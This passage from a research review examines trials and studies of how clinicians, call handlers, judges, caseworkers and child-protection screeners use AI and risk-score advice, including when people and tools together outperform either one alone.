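The researchers found that officers with and without the tool were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, to give malaria drugs without a positive test, to start treatment for high blood pressure and to refer malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which is more than the 4 cents the language model cost. But the researchers had not planned that analysis, and the 4 cents excludes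 the cost of building and supporting the software.

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' responses clinically unjustified.

Officers ignored an alert's advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of it. An officer might order the test that the alert recommended but still prescribe the unnecessary antibiotic. Such a response would look like cooperation in a simple count of accepted alerts.

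The panel may have judged the officers too harshly, since it did not meet the patients. An officer may know, for example, that a family cannot pay for a test. In the 2025 survey, one officer complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes said that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The 42 poor recommendations also matter, because some officers may accept advice without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Still, by the panel's standards, the model's recommendations were right far more often than the officers' responses, so a better model alone would not have removed most of the problem.

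Officers in the trial got no extra encouragement to use the advice. Penda's 2025 results suggest that coaching would have led them to use it more, but nobody has tested whether coaching would also have made patients healthier.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, or breast X-ray, in the Swedish screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of about 106,000 women, half of whom were randomised to a system in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up about 7%. The radiologists saw the score from the start, because the researchers wanted them to be more alert when cancer was more likely. They saw the software's marks on suspicious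 areas only after finishing an unaided reading. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were instructed to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the other, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were similar, at 772 and 765, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The score determined how many people read each examination, so the saving in labour did not depend on persuading anyone. Radiologists still used their own judgement and called back only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%, which helped to keep false alarms down. The trial cannot show how much the score, the marks and the new division of labour each contributed to the improvement.

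Finding more cancers is only useful if it spares women illness later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did meet its aim of non-inferiority by ruling out an increase of 20% or more, which is valuable because screening with the software took little more than half as many readings.

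Sensitivity was also higher in the software group. Counting interval cancers, screening caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% in the other group. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next round would probably have found many of the others at a later stage, and finding them early may help. Some may never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis), and women treated for those are harmed by treatment they didn't need. The extra cancers were mostly small and invasive, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which is reassuring. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from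 breast cancer.

The software's advantage in Sweden is also partly due to the task. A radiologist decides whether an image shows something suspicious, and a biopsy can soon show whether it is cancer. Software helps similarly during colonoscopy. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. By contrast, a clinical officer treating a feverish child has to choose among many possible questions, tests and treatments, and may never learn which choice was right.

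### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An earlier trial in Denmark tested accurate advice with little change to the work around it. When someone's heart stops, the emergency call handler has to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. At Copenhagen's emergency service, software analysed the words of each call and updated its estimate of the chance of cardiac arrest every second. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) randomised the calls in which this estimate crossed a threshold. The software showed the call handler a prominent warning in one group and hid it in the other.

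Among confirmed cardiac arrests, call handlers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the warning and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the software had raised its alert 20 seconds earlier on average. Handlers in both groups were also about equally likely to start giving instructions for chest compressions.

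The software recognised 85% of all cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the call handlers. But the trial could include only arrests that the software had flagged, and the call handlers already recognised 90.5% of those without help. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which turned out to be impossible. If the call handlers had heeded every warning, they would have caught only 22 more arrests.

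Call handlers also had good reason to doubt the warnings, since 82% of those in the warning group were false. The researchers concluded that they should have given the staff more training and that the software needed to produce fewer false alarms. Later work covers other emergencies, but much of it still tests software away from live decisions. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a stroke-detection model on past calls. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), recommends prospective tests under real conditions before services adopt such systems.

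### Where the benefit is lost

Some of the possible benefit is lost because clinicians don't always use the aids. Officers had to click a button to use Penda's first version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, discusses a trial of an AI stethoscope that doctors used less and less because it did not fit easily into their work. Doctors detected heart failure 2.3 times as often in patients they examined with the device as in apparently similar patients in the control group. But this comparison was not randomised, so it depends on how well the researchers matched the patients.

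A missed alert can have serious consequences. During the first month of the 2025 Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. The alerts did not appear reliably at that time, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the officer saw them.

Good advice can change a decision without changing the patient's health. Alastair Denniston, a researcher on the 2026 trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, many of which clear up by themselves. A patient with a cold usually recovers whether or not they take an unnecessary antibiotic. Other benefits take longer to appear than the 14 days for which the trial followed patients. Treating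 high blood pressure, for example, may prevent a stroke ten years later.

Counting every further visit as a failure can penalise officers for good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently went elsewhere for a prescription after the officer refused them one. In the 2026 trial, physicians reviewed each event, which reduced this risk.

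A comparison group that has already learned from the tool can also hide a benefit. The 2026 trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics. Some officers in the comparison group had probably just used the tool for up to 11 weeks, and anything they learned from it would have made the two groups more alike.

Small losses at each step can add up and make a tool's benefit hard to detect. Suppose that treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and that better decisions could prevent ten of those failures. The tool flags eight of the ten, officers act on five, and the new treatment works in time for three. Failures fall from 20 to 17, and under the 2026 trial's assumptions, researchers would need about 95,000 patients to detect the difference reliably. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of that trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take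 about 139,000 patients. If officers acted on all eight warnings and the treatment worked equally often, failures would fall to about 15, and a trial of about 35,000 patients would be enough.

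## When do a worker and a tool together beat either one alone?

A worker and a tool together can beat either alone when the worker has useful information the tool lacks, the two make different mistakes, and the worker can tell which to trust in a given case. Researchers call this result complementarity. Frontline workers often have the extra information, but many are poor at judging when it should outweigh the tool's advice.

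The trials described so far could not test for complementarity, because none included a group in which the tool decided alone. They compared workers who had a tool with workers who did not, so they can show that a tool improved workers' decisions, but not that a worker and a tool together decided better than the tool would have alone.

Extra information matters most when it overturns an otherwise sensible prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg can safely ignore the prediction. In Douglas County, a teacher's report of a bruise can similarly justify overriding the score, because the score leaves it out. But workers may start to see such exceptions in far too many cases.

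### A hundred cases

Suppose a worker and a tool each answer yes or no in 100 cases. The tool is right in 80 and the worker in 70. The best they can do together depends on how many mistakes they share, because choosing between their answers cannot help when both are wrong.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Tool right, worker wrong | Worker right, tool wrong | Best possible joint result | Result if a coin settles each disagreement |
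|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 75 |
| 6 | 38 | 24 | 14 | 94 | 75 |
| 2 | 46 | 28 | 18 | 98 | 75 |

In the top row, the worker's and the tool's errors overlap fully, so the worker is never right when the tool is wrong, and always following the tool is the best policy. In the bottom row, their errors barely overlap, and a worker who settled every disagreement correctly would reach 98. The middle row shows the overlap expected if their errors are unrelated.

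The last column is the same in every row. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that settling disagreements at random gives the average of the two accuracies. More generally, if the worker overrides the tool in a randomly chosen share q of their disagreements, the pair gets 80 − 10q cases right. Random overrides therefore lower the pair's accuracy below the tool's whenever the tool is more accurate than the worker, however different their errors are.

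To get above 80, the worker's overrides have to be right more often than wrong. In the bottom row, a worker who overrides the tool 20 times and is right in 12 of them brings the total to 80 + 12 − 8 = 84. This is hard because the worker is right in only 18 of the 46 disagreements (39%) and has to recognize which ones those are. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that being right in more than half of the overrides is necessary and sufficient for beating the tool, whenever the tool is more accurate than the worker and the final decision never departs from an answer on which they agree.

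The paper also examined seven clinical studies in which doctors gave their own answer, saw an AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. In one study, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time on their own and 77% with the AI system's advice, while the system alone was right 80% of the time. When the radiologists kept their own answer against the advice, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. In another study, endoscopists classifying growths in the bowel were right 77% of the time on their own and 80% with the AI system's advice, while the system alone was right 73% of the time. When the endoscopists kept their own answer against the advice, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times.

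Doctors and the AI system together beat either one alone in three of the seven studies. In all three, the doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI system. This makes sense because the more accurate of the two is right in most disagreements, so a worker who is less accurate than the tool will usually be wrong to override it.

No simple rule removes the need for judgement. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that a fixed rule for combining predictions is reliable in every situation only if it amounts to deferring to one party. As a modest alternative, it suggests having one party look only for the other's obvious mistakes. Another option is to pool many opinions so that no individual has to choose. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses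 of written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems did best because their errors tended to cancel out. Few call handlers or caseworkers can assemble such a group for each decision.

### Advice for people who will ignore some of it

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that designers should consider which decisions a tool's advice will change. Designers usually build the tool to recommend whatever would be best if everyone followed it.

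In their model, an algorithm can recommend acting, recommend not acting, or stay silent. The worker has a decision they would make if the algorithm stayed silent, and either follows a recommendation or ignores it. The model assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the algorithm recommends just because it recommends it. The average outcome is then:

outcome of the workers' own decisions + benefit of the actions that the advice adds − benefit of the actions that the advice prevents

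Advice has no effect when workers ignore it or would have done the same thing anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess use the term selective compliance for when workers ignore advice in the cases they understand well and follow it in the rest. When workers do this, the designer can fit the advice to the cases where they need help, even if this makes it worse in the others.

They tested the idea with 1,083 people online, who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Either piece of information, used perfectly, would get 76% of decisions right. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them. In sales, 60% of applicants were good, and in communications, 40% were.

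A predictive version of the algorithm gave the advice that would be best if the algorithm decided alone. It recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of them were good. But most of the type E applicants who weren't engineers were bad, so a complementary version left engineers out of the calculation and recommended rejecting type E. This was bad advice about engineers, but the designers expected participants to ignore it when judging them.

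| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions that departed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | not applicable |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

People did about as well as the algorithm alone when they received predictive advice, and beat both the algorithm and unassisted people when they received complementary advice. They also overrode the complementary advice more often, so a high override rate does not by itself mean that workers are misusing a tool.

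The experiment made it easy for participants to follow recommendations selectively. They could consult a chart showing how role and personality type determined whether an applicant was good, and they had to pass a comprehension test. The designers also knew exactly what the participants knew, while an agency buying software seldom knows this about its workers. The approach could backfire with a worker who follows every recommendation and so rejects good engineers. If an agency has only records of past unassisted decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on the mistakes in those decisions, not just on outcomes.

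Other experiments suggest that people do not naturally comply so selectively. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, summarises work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) on forecasting demand. Participants tended to give the algorithm's forecast a constant weight, whether or not their private information was valuable. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this tendency. A child protection team, for example, would be told that the score includes the family's past referrals but not the bruise.

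### Bail judges and their overrides

The most detailed evidence on real overrides comes from judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial in a large mid-Atlantic US city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, and they overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

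Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more missed hearings and new arrests, even if they choose as well as a stricter judge. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a hearing or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated least risky would have done so, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers compared judges who had received similar cases almost at random.

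On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges had similar demographics, politics and experience to the other judges, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information outside the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the other judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also overweighted weak signals such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been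 arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk on paper.

A court could not use these findings to simply keep the good judges and overrule the others, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to sort them this way. The evidence on why the judges differed is also only suggestive. The comparison assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law in that city requires, so a judge who released a defendant for the sake of a dependent child would look unskilled. However, Angelova and colleagues found similar results across several types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

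It is unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions. The *Management Science* introduction also describes a field experiment on loan applications in which people working with an algorithm did better than either people or the algorithm alone in all four versions tested. They gained most when they treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it. The judges had no comparable warning that a recommendation might be wrong.

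### The average experiment

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was for several years the standard reference on complementarity. This meta-analysis combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

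The average combines gains and losses. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better still, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

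These figures are a weak guide to any particular workplace. Many participants were students or paid online workers, and the tasks were often artificial. The comparison also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because the better party was picked after seeing the results, and chance partly decides which one looks better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

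The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments. The analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to AI Consult in Nairobi than to a child protection score.

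### Estimating a policy nobody ran

In the Larimer County trial, children seem to have suffered less harm when teams could see a score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the assisted teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because the law ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided.

They took the children whose teams had worked without the algorithm's scores and ranked them by those scores. They assumed that the algorithm would have selected the top 30% for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. Comparing these selections with the teams' decisions divides the children into four groups, shown here with invented numbers for 1,000 children.

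| Team's decision | Algorithm's decision | Children | Later hospital visits | Visits in the algorithm's best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Investigate | Do not | 210 | 50 | 50 |
| Do not | Investigate | 210 | 90 | 60 |
| Do not | Do not | 490 | 120 | 120 |
| All | | 1,000 | 300 | 270 |

Where the team and the algorithm agree, the records show the outcome. For children whom only the team investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation and tried a range of values for it. In the table, an investigation is assumed to prevent a third of the visits, which reduces 90 to 60.

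If assisted teams had 260 visits per 1,000 children, they would beat the algorithm's best case of 270. But if an investigation prevented half of the visits, the best case would fall to 255 and the algorithm would do better. The best case also favors the algorithm by assuming that the teams' own investigations prevented no visits. If they had prevented a third too, cancelling them would raise the 50 visits in the second row to 75 and the algorithm's total to 295.

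In the real data, assisted teams did better than the algorithm's best case if an investigation lowered the harm index by one standard deviation or less, and about equally well if it lowered the index by more. One standard deviation would be a very large effect, twice the gap in harm between children who were placed in foster care and those who were not. The difference between the teams and the algorithm was not statistically significant, so the data are better evidence that assisted teams did at least as well as the score alone than that they did better.

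The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that investigations do not make children worse off on average. If they did, cancelling some would help, and the supposed best case would underestimate the algorithm. The result also applies only to this score, which the developers trained to predict foster placement. Grimon and Mills also tested an imaginary algorithm that ranked children by the harm they later suffered, which no real tool could know in advance. It beat the assisted teams if investigations were very effective. A tool with better data might achieve part of that gain.

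The study also tested whether teams should have followed the highest scores more often. When teams could not see the score, the children scoring 20 whom they did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. The figure was only about 0.1 when teams could see the score. The difference is imprecisely estimated (p = 0.07), but it suggests that teams with the score had already found most of the children whom a compulsory investigation would have caught.

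This result need not conflict with the meta-analyses. The Larimer teams heard the current complaint, which was not part of the score, and they understood what went into the score. Under those conditions, a worker has a reasonable chance of overriding the score well.

### Risk and the benefit of acting

Following a risk score more closely can also be the wrong goal, because the people at highest risk are not always those an agency can help most. Suppose a job centre has one place left on a course in writing job applications. One jobseeker is out of work because the only large employer nearby has closed, and the course would cut their chance of still being out of work in a year from 80% to 78%. Another jobseeker's main problem is poor applications, and the course would cut their chance from 45% to 25%. The second should get the place, although a risk score ranks the first higher.

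Risk is a good enough guide to who should be subject to an action when the action removes nearly all of that risk. A defendant in jail can hardly miss a hearing or commit a crime in the city, so detaining the riskiest defendants prevents the most misconduct. Angelova and colleagues could therefore fairly judge bail decisions by how well they ranked defendants by risk. For visits, courses and treatments, an agency has to estimate the benefit separately, by comparing what happened to similar people with and without the help, preferably where the help was assigned at random.

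The distinction also affects how an agency should judge overrides. If a caseworker goes against the risk ranking and gives the place to the second jobseeker, the first may still be unemployed a year later, as the score predicted. An audit that checked only whether the prediction was accurate would count the override as a mistake, although it was the better use of the place.

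## Do workers follow the score, ignore it or weigh it against what they see?

Most frontline workers treat a score as one piece of evidence and trust their own reading of the case when the two conflict. How much the score sways them depends partly on the rules. Swiss job-centre staff who were free to ignore statistical advice did not change what they did. Call screeners in Allegheny County, who needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk referrals, investigated about two-thirds of them. Workers don't reliably notice when the advice is wrong. The Allegheny screeners investigated many families whose scores were mistakenly low, but doctors in experiments often followed bad advice.

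### Inside the screening meetings

The most direct evidence of how workers use a score comes from Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts covering 207 referrals. Teams could see a score for only some of these referrals, and only after forming an initial opinion.

If the score agreed with that view, the team said so and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision. Middling scores frustrated people because the team had to choose yes or no, and these scores didn't seem to favor either answer. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Teams could have used the placement rate shown on the screen for each score to decide what level of risk justified a visit, but nobody did. This may have made little difference, since the rate changes only moderately across the middle of the scale.

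Teams took very high and very low scores more seriously. But when a score contradicted their decision, they usually looked for a flaw in the score instead of reconsidering the decision. Often they blamed the score's reliance on the family's history. In one referral, a child had been injured in a fight with their mother. A worker guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's earlier record, because the software had no description of the injury. Another team screened out a referral with a score of 19, reasoning that the agency had already investigated the parents' past problems.

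Workers also considered the family's current situation. A family might already have a social worker who could look into the new concern, or the old allegations might be about a parent the child did not stay with overnight. Teams trusted reports from doctors and police more than reports from adults going through a divorce. This is situational judgement, a worker's reading of the particular case, including facts the tool does not have, and it is the main reason for leaving the decision to a person.

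Workers can use "the tool doesn't know this family" to justify almost any disagreement with the score. The workers were right that the score left out the current allegation, but they knew little else about the score. Some admitted they had not read the training materials, and some assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the model did not include them. A team that looks for flaws only in the scores it dislikes will defend its mistaken disagreements as firmly as its justified ones.

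High scores changed two decisions. In one case, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to reconsider whether scratching could explain the child's cuts. In the other, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with that decision, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to combine the two. The scores made the teams less willing to leave doubts unresolved, even though they added no facts about the allegations.

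Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions. That result is weak evidence by itself, because their estimates allow for anything from a 9% fall to a 6% rise in the odds of an investigation with each extra point. A 6% rise per point would triple the odds between scores of 1 and 20. The conversations are more informative, though they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

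### Experience, habit and time

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed public servants who used algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Avoiding the tool was less common, and deferring to it was rare. Their use of a tool depended partly on whether they understood it, saw value in it and had a chance to modify it. However, interviews detect avoidance better than deference, because people who accept a score without thinking may not realise they are doing so.

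Records of decisions can reveal habits that workers don't report. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examines 28,736 referrals in Allegheny County from December 2016 to December 2019. It compares 11 senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners, who had always had it, and 49 temporary staff. Among otherwise similar referrals, senior screeners were 0.8 percentage points more likely to investigate for each extra point on the score, and junior screeners were 1.1 percentage points more likely. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the increase is about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior screeners.

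Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners did, perhaps because they never learned to work without it. But temporary staff followed it no more closely than senior staff did. Senior screeners also investigated more families at almost every score. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of that gap. The study could not show which group made better decisions.

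A worker's use of a score may also change over time. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Each team had an hour for up to four referrals, and its members did this work only a few times a month. When the score was available, teams seemed less likely to take up low-risk referrals, and more likely to send those they did take up for an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They treated high-risk referrals much the same with or without the score. The effects were modest and faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned what they could from the score or stopped letting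 it influence them.

The limitation resembles a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort cases into groups, but these groups also differed in other ways. Once the tool was in use, morning teams investigated 48% of the children they discussed and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Unreliable timestamps made it impossible to separate the morning and afternoon meetings held before the tool arrived, so an evaluator can't tell whether the gap already existed. The fading effect is therefore plausible but needs a better test.

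The same study tested whether the colours on the screen affected decisions by comparing referrals with nearly identical risk on either side of each colour boundary. Teams were more likely to investigate, and to do so formally, when a referral was just on the red side of the boundary between orange and red. At most other boundaries nothing changed, and at one the investigation rate unexpectedly fell. With four boundaries and two outcomes, chance could produce one or two such results, but the jump at red fits the attention Douglas County's teams paid to extreme scores.

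### Rules, incentives and fear of blame

The clearest case of workers ignoring advice comes from Switzerland. In 2005, several employment offices gave a randomly chosen half of their caseworkers a statistical system that predicted how each jobseeker would fare in each available programme, such as a language or computer course. The caseworkers were free to use or ignore the predictions. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) found that the system did not significantly change which programmes caseworkers chose. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, puts the sample at 35,390 jobseekers, so the lack of a significant effect is unlikely to be due to too few jobseekers.

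The caseworkers had no obviously better method of their own. Earlier Swiss research had found that they seemed no better than random allocation at matching people to programmes. They also had little chance to discover this, because a caseworker usually learns that a client has found a job but may never hear that the client lost it six months later and registered at another office.

Some caseworkers may also have ignored the predictions because they had a different goal. The system predicted unemployment, and Swiss law gives priority to a rapid return to work. But when researchers asked caseworkers about their main goal for low-skilled clients, only about 25% named a rapid return. About 35% named lasting work, and 40% wanted to improve the client's personal situation. A caseworker who chooses a course to rebuild a client's confidence has no reason to switch to one that would get the client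 hired sooner.

Behncke and colleagues conclude that agencies need to give workers some incentive to follow the advice, but warn that taking away discretion can demoralise staff and waste what they know about their clients. In Canada, caseworkers saw a planned advice system as a threat to their jobs, and their resistance, along with concerns about data security, kept it from being tried in the field. The United States instead has a national system that ranks newly unemployed people by their risk of using up their benefits. It automatically refers those at highest risk to services until the places run out, so a caseworker's opinion of the score has little effect.

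Workers can also neglect a tool because it doesn't fit the way their organisation runs. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a risk tool introduced for sentencing in 2020. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised it. After years of public objections, the state's sentencing commission had removed so much from the tool that judges saw only the words "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants. The words were meant to suggest ordering a background report, but each county already had its own customs about when to order one, and every extra report meant more work for probation staff. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but they probably knew more about such tools than most judges, so their lack of interest is stronger evidence that judges neglected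 the tool.

Spanish police appear to be at the other extreme. VioGén, a national system, rates the risk that someone who has reported a violent partner or former partner will suffer further violence, and the rating guides how much protection the police provide. Officers can change the rating but, by most accounts, rarely do. This doesn't prove that they defer to it blindly, because an officer who agrees after a careful interview leaves the same record as one who clicks through to finish the form. Officers also answer the questions from which the software calculates the rating, so it already reflects some of their judgement.

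Rules affect how hard it is to disagree with the score, and so does the fear of blame after a bad outcome. A screener who dismisses a referral with a score of 20 leaves a record of ignoring a warning, while a needless investigation seldom harms the screener's career. Both decisions that changed in Douglas County moved towards intervention, and one team there worried that, because of the score, a supervisor would reverse its decision to screen out a referral. But fear of blame cannot explain the results in the western county, where the score seems to have mattered most for low-risk families. A low score may have helped teams justify closing a case.

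A heavy workload can make workers more likely to follow a score or more likely to ignore it. Busy workers will be tempted to follow a score that settles a hard case quickly, but to ignore advice that creates another task, as it did in Pennsylvania.

### When the score is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see how workers respond to wrong scores in real cases. For more than two years after the tool's launch in August 2016, the software sometimes read nonzero items in a family's history as zero. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners had seen with recalculated ones. Most of the scores screeners had seen were the same as the recalculated ones or close to them, and those that differed were usually too low.

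Screeners often made up for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the referrals that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the rest. The agency went on to offer services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They treated these referrals much like those with correct scores, except at the top of the range, where the software marked referrals as "mandatory" and screeners needed approval to dismiss them. They investigated 66% of all referrals marked mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory in error. Cheng and Chouldechova later compared referrals with the same displayed score and similar allegations. Screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate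 if the score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high. Screeners' experience made no clear difference.

Screeners may have produced these results without noticing the errors. Suppose 100 referrals display a score of 13, but half should have displayed 18. A screener who spots the errors will investigate a larger share of the underrated families than of the others, but so will a screener who never looks at the score and just reads the records, because the underrated families have worse histories.

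Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. Among referrals that should have carried the mandatory mark, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The link between scores and decisions also strengthened after the county repaired the fault in early 2019. In comparable analyses by Cheng and Chouldechova, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.6 percentage points during the fault and 1.9 percentage points after it. Workers may have come to trust the tool more, but the link would also have strengthened if they were mainly responding to the records, which a correct score summarises better.

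The score probably had some influence, since decisions matched it more closely after the launch than before. The screening rate for referrals that should have been marked mandatory rose suddenly from 58% to 71%, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. But if the displayed score made little difference within this group, it is unclear how the tool caused the whole rise.

A few of the apparent errors may not have been errors. The recalculated scores used later versions of the files, in which a different adult might appear as the suspected abuser. If an investigation identified someone with a long record, the recalculated score would rise and the original would look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this mattered less than the software fault.

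Doctors have had more trouble with bad advice in controlled experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned one group to get suggestions without errors and the other to get suggestions with serious mistakes inserted. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

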